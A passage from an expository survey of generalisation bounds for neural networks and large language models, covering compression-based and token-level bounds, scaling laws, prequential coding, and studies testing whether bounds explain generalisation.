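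2. The short list determines the entries of all the thin matrices.
3. Towards the end, training rounds the numbers in the list to a few possible values, and a code gives the commonest values the shortest names.

The description consists of the coded list and the settings chosen along the way, such as its length and the value of α. To save time, Lotfi and colleagues measured the training loss on 10,000 randomly chosen documents, which adds about 0.2 nats to the bound at δ = 0.01.

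The table gives their results, converted from bits to nats per token.

| Training method | Bound | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 8.40 | 7.29 |
| Thin matrices only | 9.07 | 7.77 |
| Short list only | 10.11 | 9.60 |
| Ordinary training | 49.0 | 3.01 |
| Uniform guessing | 10.83 | 10.83 |

SubLoRA gave the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models. However, the compressed model has more than twice the validation loss of the ordinary one, and its text is often ungrammatical.

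A bound of 8.40 nats also certifies very little about language. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bound got worse but stayed below the loss from random guessing. A model can therefore have a non-vacuous bound just by learning which words are common and which tend to occur together.

Larger models trained on the same corpus, with 354 to 849 million weights, had bounds between 8.28 and 8.39 nats. These were slightly lower than the smallest model's bound, even though the smallest model had received most of the tuning. A penalty based on the number of weights would have grown considerably with model size.

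### Drawing the next token again

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) later found a way to count every token as a data point, in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. Let d(i) be the expected loss on token i, given all the tokens before it, minus the actual loss on token i. The earlier tokens affect both the model's prediction and the true probabilities, but once they are fixed, d(i) has expectation zero. The running total of the d(i) is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value.

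Hoeffding's proof needs independence only to split one expectation into m factors. With a martingale, the factors can be bounded one at a time, starting with the last. Given all the earlier tokens, the expectation of exp(s·d(m)) is at most exp(s²Δ²/8). The same bound holds for d(m−1) given the tokens before it, and repeating this step back to the first token gives Azuma's inequality. The penalty is the same as before, but with m equal to the number of tokens. For OpenWebText, this makes the penalty for a given model about 34 times smaller.

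In exchange, the bound now limits a different quantity:

(1/m) × sum over i of E[loss on a fresh token i, given the actual tokens before it]

The bound concerns the model's expected loss when the next token is drawn again but its context stays as it was in the training text. If the training text contains "She ordered a cup of tea", this is the expected loss if the same opening continued with tea, coffee or anything else at their true frequencies. A model that had memorised "tea" and gave it a probability of 0.999 would have a high expected loss. But if a context allows only one continuation, memorising it is enough for a low loss. The bound also does not cover contexts that are absent from the training text.

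Lotfi and colleagues argue that the quantity is still informative because most contexts allow several plausible next tokens. Using LLaMA2-7B as a stand-in for the true distribution, they found high entropy at many positions, including late in a context of 1,024 tokens. They also estimated the resampled loss for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a correlation of 0.979 with accuracy on other tasks. A high correlation is weaker evidence here because GPT-2 has only four sizes and nearly every measure of quality improves with size.

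Some uses of a model depend on how well it predicts in its training contexts. For example, biologists who design antibodies often start from a known sequence and use a model to choose which amino acids to change. For an antibody-sequence model with 94 million weights, the bound on cross-entropy was 1.12 nats, compared with 3.37 for guessing.

### Bounds for models in use

With a smaller penalty for each bit, extreme compression no longer pays. SubLoRA has a token-level bound of 7.27 nats on GPT-2 small. A milder restriction, which builds each weight matrix from two matrices consisting mostly of zeros, brings the bound down to 5.30. Simply rounding the weights of published models after ordinary training also works:

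| Model | Text | Bound (nats) | Chance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | OpenWebText | 5.27 | 10.83 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | OpenWebText | 5.89 | 10.83 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | OpenWebText | 7.26 | 10.83 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | Amber | 2.97 | 10.37 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | Amber | 3.13 | 10.37 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | Amber | 4.43 | 10.37 |

Amber is a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. The LLaMA2 models, rounded to 2 bits per weight, write fluent text, unlike the SubLoRA models. Lotfi and colleagues did not know what text LLaMA2 had been trained on, but the bound holds whether or not that text included Amber, because it applies simultaneously to every model with a given description length.

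Within each family, larger models have worse bounds, although they predict text better. With α = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.8 nats for 7 billion weights and 2.5 nats for 70 billion. The amount of text is the same for both, so ten times as many weights multiply the penalty by √10.

Lotfi and colleagues also tested whether a simpler model could have an equally strong guarantee. They computed bounds for Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of what followed the same few tokens in the training data, and for versions of GPT-2 small restricted to equally short contexts.

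| Tokens of context | GPT-2 bound (nats) | Markov chain bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 15.5 |
| 1,024 | 5.3 | – |

The chain's bound rises once the chain has to store counts for longer contexts, while GPT-2's bound continues to fall. These are upper bounds, so a chain's actual loss may be much lower. Even a list of token frequencies has a bound of 7.8 nats, lower than the 8.40 that SubLoRA achieved at document level.

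Rounding a model's weights affects some of what it has learned more than the rest. In a separate experiment, Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by short formulas and on random ones. As the rounding became coarser, the models lost the random sequences much sooner than the formula-generated ones. A bound on a heavily compressed model may therefore describe a model that has lost much of what the original memorised.

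### The compute-optimal scaling law

People usually enlarge the training set along with the model, so a comparison on fixed text does not show what happens to the gap in practice. Finzi and colleagues studied models that make the best use of a given computing budget. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. In the Chinchilla formula, the loss is E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where α is an exponent and has nothing to do with smoothing. With the budget fixed, increasing N by 1 per cent means reducing D by about 1 per cent. At the best split, the gain from more weights exactly cancels the loss from less data:

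αA/N^α = βB/D^β

If α and β are equal, the ratio D/N is the same for every budget. Fits to real training runs give the two exponents similar values, and Finzi and colleagues take the ratio to be 20 tokens per weight. A model with a billion weights then needs 20 billion tokens, and a hundred times the computing power calls for ten times as many weights and ten times as many tokens.

Under this law, a model description that uses a fixed number of bits per weight also uses a fixed number of bits per training token. A token-level penalty of the earlier kind would therefore stay constant as models grew, while the reducible part of their training loss shrank.

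### Finzi's theorem, term by term

Suppose rounding reduces each weight to b bits. The complexity C is the length of the description in nats per training token:

C = (N/D)·b·ln 2 + a negligible term that depends on δ

The theorem concerns a smoothed version of the rounded model. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected loss on resampled next tokens is at most

training loss of the original model + C·ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

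where V is the size of the vocabulary.

Azuma's inequality multiplies the whole range of the loss, about 13 nats, by √(C/2). Finzi and colleagues proved a sharper, Freedman-type inequality that multiplies the range by C and only the measured variation in the losses by √C. Because C is well below 1, it is smaller than its square root, so the range adds less to the bound.

C·ln V is the complexity, C, multiplied by the loss from uniform guessing, ln V. This term appears because the smoothed model's worst-case loss is about ln V plus ln(1/α), where α is the amount of smoothing.

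Σ is the loss variation. For each token, the program calculates the difference between the model's loss and the average loss it would have if the token were drawn from the model's predicted probabilities. Σ is at most twice the root mean square of these differences, and it can be calculated from the training text. It cannot reach zero for text, because even a perfect model would have a higher loss on some tokens than on others.

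Smoothing mixes uniform guesses into the model's predictions with weight α. The worst-case loss then contains an extra ln(1/α), which adds C·ln(1/α) to the bound, and the ordinary loss rises by up to −ln(1 − α). Setting α to about C/(1 + C) keeps the sum of these two increases below √(2C).

The quantisation gap is the increase in training loss caused by rounding the weights.

Finzi and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of 50,000, 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight. C is then 3 × 0.693/20 = 0.104, which they round up to 1/9. They take Σ and the quantisation gap to be about 0.1 each.

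| Term | Calculation | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| C·ln V | 11/9 | 1.22 |
| Loss variation | 0.1 × 1/3 | 0.03 |
| Smoothing cost | √(2/9) | 0.47 |
| Quantisation gap | measured | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.8 |

For a model with a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound on test loss is about 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for guessing. The penalty added to the training loss is therefore about 1.8 nats, whereas Azuma's inequality would have given about 3.3 for the same model. The actual gap between training and test loss is far smaller than either penalty.

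### The Pythia models

Finzi and colleagues tested the theorem on Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights whose training text and intermediate versions are public. They chose versions trained on about 20 tokens per weight and rounded the weights to 4 bits. The rounding failed on the largest model, which they left out.

As the models grew, the guaranteed loss fell along with the training loss. The loss variation followed the curve

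Σ = 0.27 + 8,337/N^0.54

This gives about 0.75 for 70 million weights and 0.39 for a billion, both higher than the 0.1 in the worked example. Using 0.39 in that example would raise its total by about 0.1 nats. The quantisation gap also shrank as the models grew.

The two largest terms did not shrink as models grew. At 4 bits and 20 tokens per weight, C·ln V is about 1.5 nats and the smoothing term about 0.5, so the guaranteed limit on the gap between training and test cross-entropy cannot fall below about 2 nats. Larger models may tolerate coarser rounding, which would reduce C, but there was little sign of this with the rounding method used here.

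Training on more text per weight helps much more. For a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, the two terms add up to less than 0.1 nats at 4 bits per weight, though the quantisation gap would still have to be measured.

Like the earlier token-level bounds, the theorem covers only next-token loss on contexts from the training text. Finzi and colleagues expect a model that does well on those contexts to do well on whole new sequences too, but they don't prove it. They also note that the bound doesn't cover the quality of the text a model generates, which may be what matters in practice.

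### Information as area under the loss curve

A billion weights rounded to 4 bits each take up 4 billion bits, even if the model has learned almost nothing. Prequential coding instead measures the information in a model through its training data. Suppose a sender, Alice, wants to transmit the training text to Bob. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure this way, but for labels rather than text. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained models and the same training program.

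1. Alice encodes the first batch of text using the model's predictions. This takes as many nats as the model's total loss on that batch.
2. Bob decodes the batch, and both of them train their models on it. The two models stay identical.
3. They repeat this for each batch until Bob has all the text and the finished model.

The total length of the messages is the area under the training loss curve. If the same text were encoded with the finished model, the length would be the model's final loss multiplied by the number of tokens. The difference between the two lengths is an estimate of the information the model has learned.

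For example, suppose four batches of a million tokens each have losses of 11, 6, 4 and 3 nats per token before the model trains on them, and the finished model has a loss of 3 nats per token on all the text. Alice sends 24 million nats. Encoding the text with the finished model would take 12 million, so the other 12 million nats, or about 17 million bits, describe the model, regardless of how many weights it has.

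The scaling law makes it possible to predict this quantity. If the loss after k tokens is a constant plus B/k^β, the area above the final loss, divided by the D training tokens, is about

C ≈ [β/(1 − β)]·B/D^β

With β = 0.37, C, the information per token, is about 0.59 times the part of the loss that more data could remove. Ten times as much data multiplies the total information by about 4.3 but reduces C by 57 per cent. C·ln V falls at the same rate, so the predicted gap shrinks as models and datasets grow together. In Pythia, the measured information grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights.

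For the model sizes tested, prequential coding gives worse bounds than rounding the weights. For a Pythia model with a billion weights, the fitted curve gives about 19 billion bits, while rounding to 4 bits per weight gives 4 billion. Finzi and colleagues expect prequential coding to give better bounds than rounding once models reach around 20 to 30 billion weights.

The prediction also leaves some doubt about whether the gap could come to dominate test loss. The smoothing term contains √C, so it falls only half as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as the part of the loss that more data removes. In large enough models, it would be the largest reducible term. Finzi and colleagues suspect that a better treatment of the unbounded loss would eliminate the smoothing term. They also acknowledge that the shape of the loss curve implies a low C but does not explain why the curve has that shape.

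### From an estimate to a working code

Subtracting the bits needed to encode the text is not a rigorous step. The finished model's loss gives only an upper limit on that number of bits once the model is known, whereas an upper limit on the information in the model would require a lower limit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also describes the method as useful but not rigorous. Alice has no message of the reduced length from which Bob could rebuild the model, so a bound based on the estimate is a prediction that is not guaranteed to hold.

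For networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, Yang and colleagues proved that the area under the loss curve and above the final loss is, on average, an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights. The code used to describe the weights is based on how the training program's results vary with the labels. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this area had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the generalisation gap. But the theorem does not extend to language models with a training loss of around 2 nats.

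*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) solved the problem for language models with a different code. A student model generates text, and a teacher model, which usually learns from real text, selects which of it the student trains on. Alice and Bob have identical copies of the student and the same random numbers, so both can produce the same numbered list of candidate batches. Alice uses the teacher to choose a candidate so that the chosen batch is a random draw from the teacher's distribution. She then sends Bob only the batch's number, and both train their copies of the student on that batch, so Bob doesn't need the teacher.

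The average length of a message is about the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the teacher from the student. Suppose the student gives "tea" and "coffee" a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Sending a particular word takes 0.69 nats. Sending a random draw from the teacher adds about 0.02 nats, provided that the batch is large enough to make the fixed overhead of a message negligible. The code therefore avoids the bits that prequential coding uses to encode the unpredictable details of the text.

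Transmitting a model in this way could be far too slow, because Alice may have to search through an enormous number of candidates. But a bound requires only the length of the code, which Qiu and colleagues can calculate with 2.33 times the compute of ordinary training. For compute-optimal models, the length is about 1 bit per weight. Using this length in Finzi's formula would reduce the sum of C·ln V and the smoothing term from 2.0 to about 0.64 nats.

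The resulting bounds are the tightest so far for compute-optimal language models with billions of weights. They are tighter than bounds based on 4-bit rounding, even assuming that rounding does not increase the loss. The bound on the gap between training and test loss shrinks as a power of model size. The guarantee applies to the student, whose loss is slightly higher than the teacher's.

### Counting features instead of weights

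Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, base their penalty on the model's internal features rather than its weights. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the values inside a layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The penalty depends on the number of ways to choose the pool of features that the text activates. Two further terms account for the autoencoder's error and for features missing from the pool.

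The bound on smoothed loss was 10.29 nats for GPT-2 small and 9.43 nats for Gemma-2B, compared with 10.83 and 12.46 nats for guessing. These bounds apply to the original, uncompressed models. But Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal calculated them from 70,000 held-out sequences after the models were fixed, and they acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality would be tighter. With that inequality, the penalty for Gemma-2B would be about 0.06 nats instead of 4.5.

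They accept the looser bound because they want to connect generalisation with sparse features. This connection has little support, since Gemma's pool contained about 16,000 of the 16,384 features in the dictionary. The penalty is also larger than necessary. Choosing 16,000 features to keep is the same as choosing fewer than 400 to leave out, and counting the choices exactly would cut the penalty to about 1.5 nats.

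### Prompts and reinforcement learning

A bound is easier to obtain for a small change to an existing model, because only the change has to be described. These bounds apply to the model's error rate, not its cross-entropy.

The smallest way to adapt a pretrained model is to change its prompt. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) searched for an instruction that would make Gemini 2.0 Flash recognise hate speech. Their prior was the probability a language model assigns to the prompt's wording, given a short description of the task. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a negative log-probability of 17 nats under this prior. A long, detailed prompt that they had optimised for accuracy alone had a negative log-probability of 83 nats, and its bound was vacuous.

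For the short prompt, the bound on the error rate was 46.8 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, and the measured test error was 11.2 per cent. Madras and colleagues say that the bound is not yet low enough to be useful, though they had only 150 to 300 examples. They cite earlier bounds for image-classification prompts that used far more data and came within a few percentage points of the test error.

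Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound the accuracy of models trained by trial and error on tasks where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics and coding. Such a model samples its answers at random, so its score on a question varies from one attempt to the next. To separate this randomness from the model, they add random numbers from a fixed distribution to the logits and choose the token with the highest total. This gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, but the answer is now completely determined by the question, the random numbers and the weights. The bound is then

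accuracy on new questions ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n)·√([b ln 2 + 2 ln b + ln(2/δ)]/(2m))

where m is the number of training questions, n is the number of answers sampled for each, and b is the length in bits of the change to the weights.

To make b small, they first trained a large adapter for Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-weight model. They then trained a tiny adapter to imitate the large one and rounded each of its numbers to one of five values. The tiny adapter retained 84 to 97 per cent of the large adapter's accuracy. With about 456,000 mathematics questions, a penalty of 7 to 8 percentage points implies that the tiny adapter takes up about a kilobyte.

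Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the compressed model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. Some of the improvement over the base model may come from learning the required answer format. In general knowledge, for instance, an answer counted as correct only if it was in a box and matched the reference exactly.

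The guarantee covers the model with the tiny adapter, on new questions of the same kind. Zhu and colleagues have not shown that such small adapters work for much larger models. Bazinet and colleagues' disagreement method might extend the guarantee to the model with the large adapter, if that model usually agrees with the one with the tiny adapter. They applied the method to a GPT-2 classifier of product reviews.

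The prompt and reinforcement learning bounds both assume that the base model was fixed independently of the examples. Public datasets may break this assumption, because the pretraining data could have included some of their questions and answers.

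## Whether a tight bound explains generalisation

Some bounds for image classifiers come close to the measured test error. Researchers also want a bound to explain why a network predicts well, and a bound can be correct and close to the test error without explaining this.

### Guarantee, tightness and explanation

A bound is a valid guarantee if the data meet the assumptions of its theorem. It is tight if its value is close to the true test loss. It explains generalisation if the quantities in its penalty keep the test loss low. The bound should then rise and fall with the test loss when the data, the architecture or the training changes.

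For large networks, a VC bound is valid but loose. A held-out set gives a tight guarantee without explaining why the network generalises. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, call this guarantee "essentially silent" as a theory because it depends on every detail of the learned weights and the data.

A bound whose prior was trained on part of the data has much the same weakness. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* bounds CIFAR-10 error at 58.2 per cent with a prior fixed independently of the images, and at 16.6 per cent with a prior trained on some of them. The paper also applied Hoeffding's inequality to the errors that such a trained prior, used alone, made on the remaining images. The resulting bound matched or beat earlier bounds that used trained priors. The paper therefore argues that bounds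 with data-independent priors, though looser, are more informative about generalisation.

A tight bound can depend on something that has no effect on test error. Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine as an example. This linear classifier has the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and one bound on its test error grows with the length of that vector. Suppose the bound matches the measured error. Dividing all the weights by 1,000 would leave every prediction the same, but the formula would then give a value far too low. The short weight vector was a sign that the classes were well separated, but it did not itself make the classifier accurate.

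Dziugaite and colleagues add that the best explanation depends on the cases it has to cover. If there are far more examples than input dimensions, the VC bound is enough to explain why the classifier works. But if the classifier works equally well as the number of dimensions grows, an argument from margins may explain this where the VC bound cannot.

A quantity can also predict which networks generalise without guaranteeing anything about their error. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) lists seven requirements for a good theory. Its predictions should follow the true error when the difficulty of the data, the size of the training set, the architecture or the optimiser changes. They should also be non-vacuous, quick to compute and rigorously proved. Researchers can test the first four requirements even for a vacuous bound, by checking whether it ranks networks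 correctly.

### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using every combination of three options for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. Repeated runs and a second dataset, photographs of house numbers, brought the total to over 10,000 networks.

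Each run stopped when the training cross-entropy reached about 0.01 nats. If every network had trained for the same number of epochs, those that learned faster would have finished with a lower training loss, which alone could have predicted much of the difference in generalisation. Jiang and colleagues chose cross-entropy over training error because it still distinguishes networks after the error has reached zero. Almost all the networks classified more than 99 per cent of their training images correctly, but their generalisation gaps varied widely.

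For about 40 measures, Jiang and colleagues then calculated Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of networks that a measure puts in the right order of generalisation gap, minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A measure that detected only a network's depth and otherwise guessed would still score 0.362, so they also calculated τ among networks that differed in just one setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings. On this stricter score, the same measure gets only 0.11.

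| Measure | τ over all pairs | Average over single settings |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Remaining differences in training cross-entropy | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The spectral bound put about 77 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, and its correlation was negative for each of the seven settings. The bound is a proven theorem, so a valid guarantee can still rank most pairs incorrectly.

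The best measure, sharpness, is based on the smallest change to the weights, relative to their size, that can raise the training error to 10 per cent. Its average score slightly exceeded the 0.49 that Jiang and colleagues got when they ranked networks by their true gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points. It still put about a quarter of all pairs of networks in the wrong order. They derived the measure from a generalisation bound but kept only one part of the formula, so it gives no guarantee.

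These correlations are weak evidence about causes. A setting such as the learning rate might change both the sharpness and the gap without either affecting the other. Jiang and colleagues call their stricter score only a small step towards distinguishing such a shared cause from a direct effect. They also tested only fairly small convolutional networks on two image datasets, without data augmentation.

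### Failures that an average hides

Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because a theory that is always wrong about one change can still have a good average score if it predicts most of the others correctly. They wanted a theory to be judged by its worst result, because they thought it should hold in every setting it is meant to cover.

Dziugaite and colleagues compared 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs of training runs, using CIFAR-10 and the Street View House Numbers dataset. Each comparison involved two sets of training choices that differed in only one of learning rate, width, depth, dataset or training set size. Ten runs of each set gave 100 pairs, and they recorded how often a measure wrongly predicted which network would have the larger generalisation gap. They left out pairs whose gaps were so close that the difference could be noise.

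For each of the 24 measures, there was at least one comparison in which it was wrong every time. This is a severe test, because a single failure among many comparisons is enough to fail it. Dziugaite and colleagues treat the result as a reason to look for where each measure works:

- **Training set size.** Most measures correctly predicted that more data would shrink the gap. Some based on the size of the weights grew with more data instead, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
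- **Depth.** Most measures did badly. One based on flat minima worked well when networks went from three layers to four, but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all its failures were on CIFAR-10.
- **Width.** No measure was reliable, partly because there was little to predict. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference in generalisation larger than the noise.

### Why no formula can be tight everywhere

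Gastpar and colleagues prove that no formula can estimate test error accurately in every case if it uses only the training set, the trained model and the class of possible models. If the class has a large VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, then for any such formula there are algorithms and data distributions for which the estimate is wrong by at least about 1/8 at least about half the time.

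To see why, suppose a class of networks can produce every possible binary labelling of a collection of 100,000 photographs. Someone chooses the true labelling uniformly at random and draws 50,000 training images from the collection. Test images come from the same collection.

1. One algorithm happens to favour the true labelling and returns it. Its test error is zero.
2. Another algorithm returns a random labelling from among all those that fit the training set. At least half the photographs are missing from that set, and it mislabels about half of these, so its test error is at least about 25 per cent.
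3. Given the training set, the true labelling is equally likely to be any labelling that fits. The models returned by the two algorithms therefore have the same distribution, and nobody can tell from the model and the training set which algorithm produced them.
4. A formula must give the same value in both cases. A value of 12.5 per cent is wrong by at least about 12.5 points in both, and any other value is further out in one of them.

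A valid upper bound must also hold for the second algorithm, so it must usually be at least about 25 per cent for the first, whose true error is zero.

The theorem covers labellings unrelated to what the photographs show, so it does not imply that a particular bound is loose for networks trained on real labels. Gastpar and colleagues accept that one can often check by experiment whether it is. But the theorem does imply that if a bound turns out to be tight, it is tight because of some property of the data or the algorithm. For Dziugaite and Roy's bound on handwritten digits, Gastpar and colleagues suggest that the property may be that training finds a flat minimum near its random starting point. To explain generalisation, one would also have to say why training finds such a minimum for those data.

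A formula that takes the learning algorithm into account can do better. For example, if an algorithm returns the same model whatever the data, the training error is a good estimate of the test error. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns a sufficiently rich set of patterns well, no formula can estimate its error accurately for all distributions.

One of their examples uses inputs that are lists of d whole numbers from 0 to 10. The label is the remainder when a weighted sum of these numbers is divided by 11. Two different rules agree on one input in eleven, so the error of a learned rule is either zero or about 91 per cent. With fewer than d examples, several rules fit the data. An algorithm that favours certain rules has zero error when the true rule is one of them, but the same examples could have come from a rule it does not favour. For algorithms with a bias of this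 kind, every estimate of the error is off by at least 45 percentage points at least 40 per cent of the time for some true rules, compared with half the time for a coin toss between the two possible errors.

Gastpar and colleagues see two ways to avoid this limit. A theorem can state the distributions for which its bound should be tight, or it can assume that the algorithm cannot learn the sets of patterns that cause the problem. Using held-out data also avoids the limit, because they add information that is not in the training set. Some existing bounds depend on both the algorithm and the distribution and can be tight, but Gastpar and colleagues find that these bounds do not reveal which properties make them tight.

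### Measures that change when the test error does not

In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025, revised 2026) test how much measures of generalisation change when the training settings change slightly. They argue that a good measure should not change much, because such changes often have little effect on a network's test error.

One of Zhang and Louis's main examples is the path norm, which did fairly well in Jiang's ranking. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds the network an input of all ones, adds up the outputs and takes the square root. Zhang and Louis also divide by the square root of the number of training examples. They trained a ResNet-50 on training sets of 100 to 50,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

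| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm with few images | Change as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum, 0.01 | about 100,000 | falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | about 0.1 | rises and falls |
| Adam, 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | falls about 10,000-fold |

The test error was similar in all three cases. In another experiment, Zhang and Louis gave some of the training images wrong labels. As the number of wrong labels increased, the path norm rose at some learning rates and fell at others.

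These striking cases are not typical. Across six combinations of dataset and architecture, Zhang and Louis compared runs whose test errors were within 1 percentage point of each other. Between two such runs, the path norm typically differed by a factor of about 2.9, and a standard PAC-Bayes measure by a factor of 1.7. The product of the layers' spectral norms typically differed by a factor of about 10²⁸, because small differences multiply over many layers.

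In some networks, the measures can change while the test error stays exactly the same. Normalisation layers can cancel the overall size of the weights, so doubling all the weights leaves every output unchanged. Zhang and Louis prove that, in such a network, a fixed learning rate gives the same function at every step as an exponentially growing learning rate with suitably adjusted weight decay. The growing learning rate makes the weights much larger, which raises path norms and several PAC-Bayes measures by many orders of magnitude.

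A measure can also be too insensitive. With the training settings held fixed, the standard PAC-Bayes measure had almost the same value for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although the networks' test errors differed greatly. The number of weights is stable under changes of optimiser, but it predicts generalisation poorly. Zhang and Louis accept that stability is necessary but not sufficient.

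### What makes the compression bound tight

Zhang and Louis also examined the bound from *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. That paper compresses a network by training only a short list of numbers that determine its weights, then rounding those numbers. The compressed network had a large training error, which rose towards its test error as the training set grew. Its description length hardly changed, whether the images were digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound mainly measures how well the compression works and does not reflect how hard the data are to learn.

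This result comes partly from fixing the length of the list, which was 3,500 or 10,000 numbers in the reported CIFAR-10 runs, regardless of how many training images there were. The original method tries lists of different lengths and keeps the one with the lowest bound, so its description can grow when more data make a longer list worthwhile. A description length that stays flat when the list length is fixed is therefore weak evidence against the method as a whole.

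The point about training error is stronger. A network with so few parameters cannot memorise a large training set, so its training and test errors must be close. The original network has almost no training error, so it may predict well for a different reason.

The compression paper gives some evidence that its bounds are tight for the same reason the networks generalise, because the bounds get better or worse when generalisation should. They get worse when the pixels of the images are shuffled, which makes the task harder for a convolutional network. They improve when the network has first trained on other images and, on rotated digits, when the architecture is designed to treat rotated images alike.

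### The marginal-likelihood bound

Zhang and Louis prefer a bound that does not use the trained weights at all. Valle-Pérez and Louis derived it for classification with two classes. Let p be the probability that a network with random weights gives every one of the m training examples its correct label. Statisticians call p the marginal likelihood. Now draw a function at random from those that fit all the training labels, with the same relative probabilities as under random weights. Its test error ε satisfies

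−ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/p) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)]/(m − 1)

except with probability δ over the training set and γ over the choice of function. This is a PAC-Bayes bound whose posterior is the prior restricted to functions that fit the data, which is why the penalty contains ln(1/p). It concerns functions rather than weights, so two networks that make the same predictions count as one.

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, δ and γ are both 0.01, and p is e^(−1,000). The bound on the test error is then 9.7 per cent. If every labelling were equally likely under random weights, p would be 2^(−10,000) and the bound would be 50.1 per cent, about the same as guessing. On this explanation, a network generalises because its architecture makes the correct labels far more probable than a typical labelling before training.

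Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound in more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets. It was non-vacuous and followed the true error when they changed the dataset, the number of examples or the architecture. Zhang and Louis later tested it on digits with shuffled pixels. Shuffling every image in the same way makes the task harder for a ResNet but leaves it unchanged for a fully connected network, which has no information about which pixels are neighbours. Shuffling each image differently destroys almost all the useful information for both networks.

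| Network and pixel order | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, original | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected, same shuffle | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected, independent shuffles | 49–50% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50, original | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% |
| ResNet-50, same shuffle | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-50, independent shuffles | 44–46% | 50.4% |

Depending on the optimiser and the stopping rule, the path norm of the ResNet ranged from 0.016 to 3,375 in these experiments.

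The bound covers the error rate, not cross-entropy. It applies to a function chosen at random from those that fit the data, and this function may not behave like the trained network. Computing p exactly is impractical, so Valle-Pérez and Louis approximate it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that describes very wide networks with random weights. The theorem is rigorous, but the numbers in the table depend on this approximation, so they are not strict guarantees. The Gaussian process also does not model how a real network learns new features during training.

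The bound has the same value for every optimiser and learning rate, so it passes Zhang and Louis's stability test automatically but cannot explain differences that these settings cause. In Jiang's experiments, networks trained with larger learning rates usually had smaller gaps, with a τ of 0.73 when only the learning rate changed.

Zhang and Louis discuss a general form of this objection, that a measure should respond to the choice of optimiser because that choice affects which function a network learns. They agree that it should respond when the predictions change, and object only to measures that vary greatly when the predictions and test error barely change. They also tested some versions of these measures that correct for the size of the weights, such as the path norm divided by the margin, and found that trends could still reverse. This weakens the possible reply that newer versions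 already make this correction.

They also consider that their preferred bound may be stable only because it ignores things that matter in practice, such as data augmentation and feature learning. They describe it as a standard of comparison rather than a complete theory. If the bound stopped following the test error where these things matter, while a measure based on the trained network still followed it, they would count that as evidence for the other measure.

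## Why training tends to find networks that generalise

The marginal-likelihood bound ignores the optimiser, but training arrives at one of the many networks that fit the data, and some of those generalise very badly. Suppose 40,000 CIFAR-10 images keep their true labels and another 10,000 get random ones. Zhang's networks could fit mixtures like this perfectly, so there are weights that classify all 40,000 images correctly and misclassify about 90 per cent of the other 10,000. These weights have a training loss near zero on the 40,000 alone, so ordinary training on those images could end there. In practice it ends at weights that classify most new images correctly.

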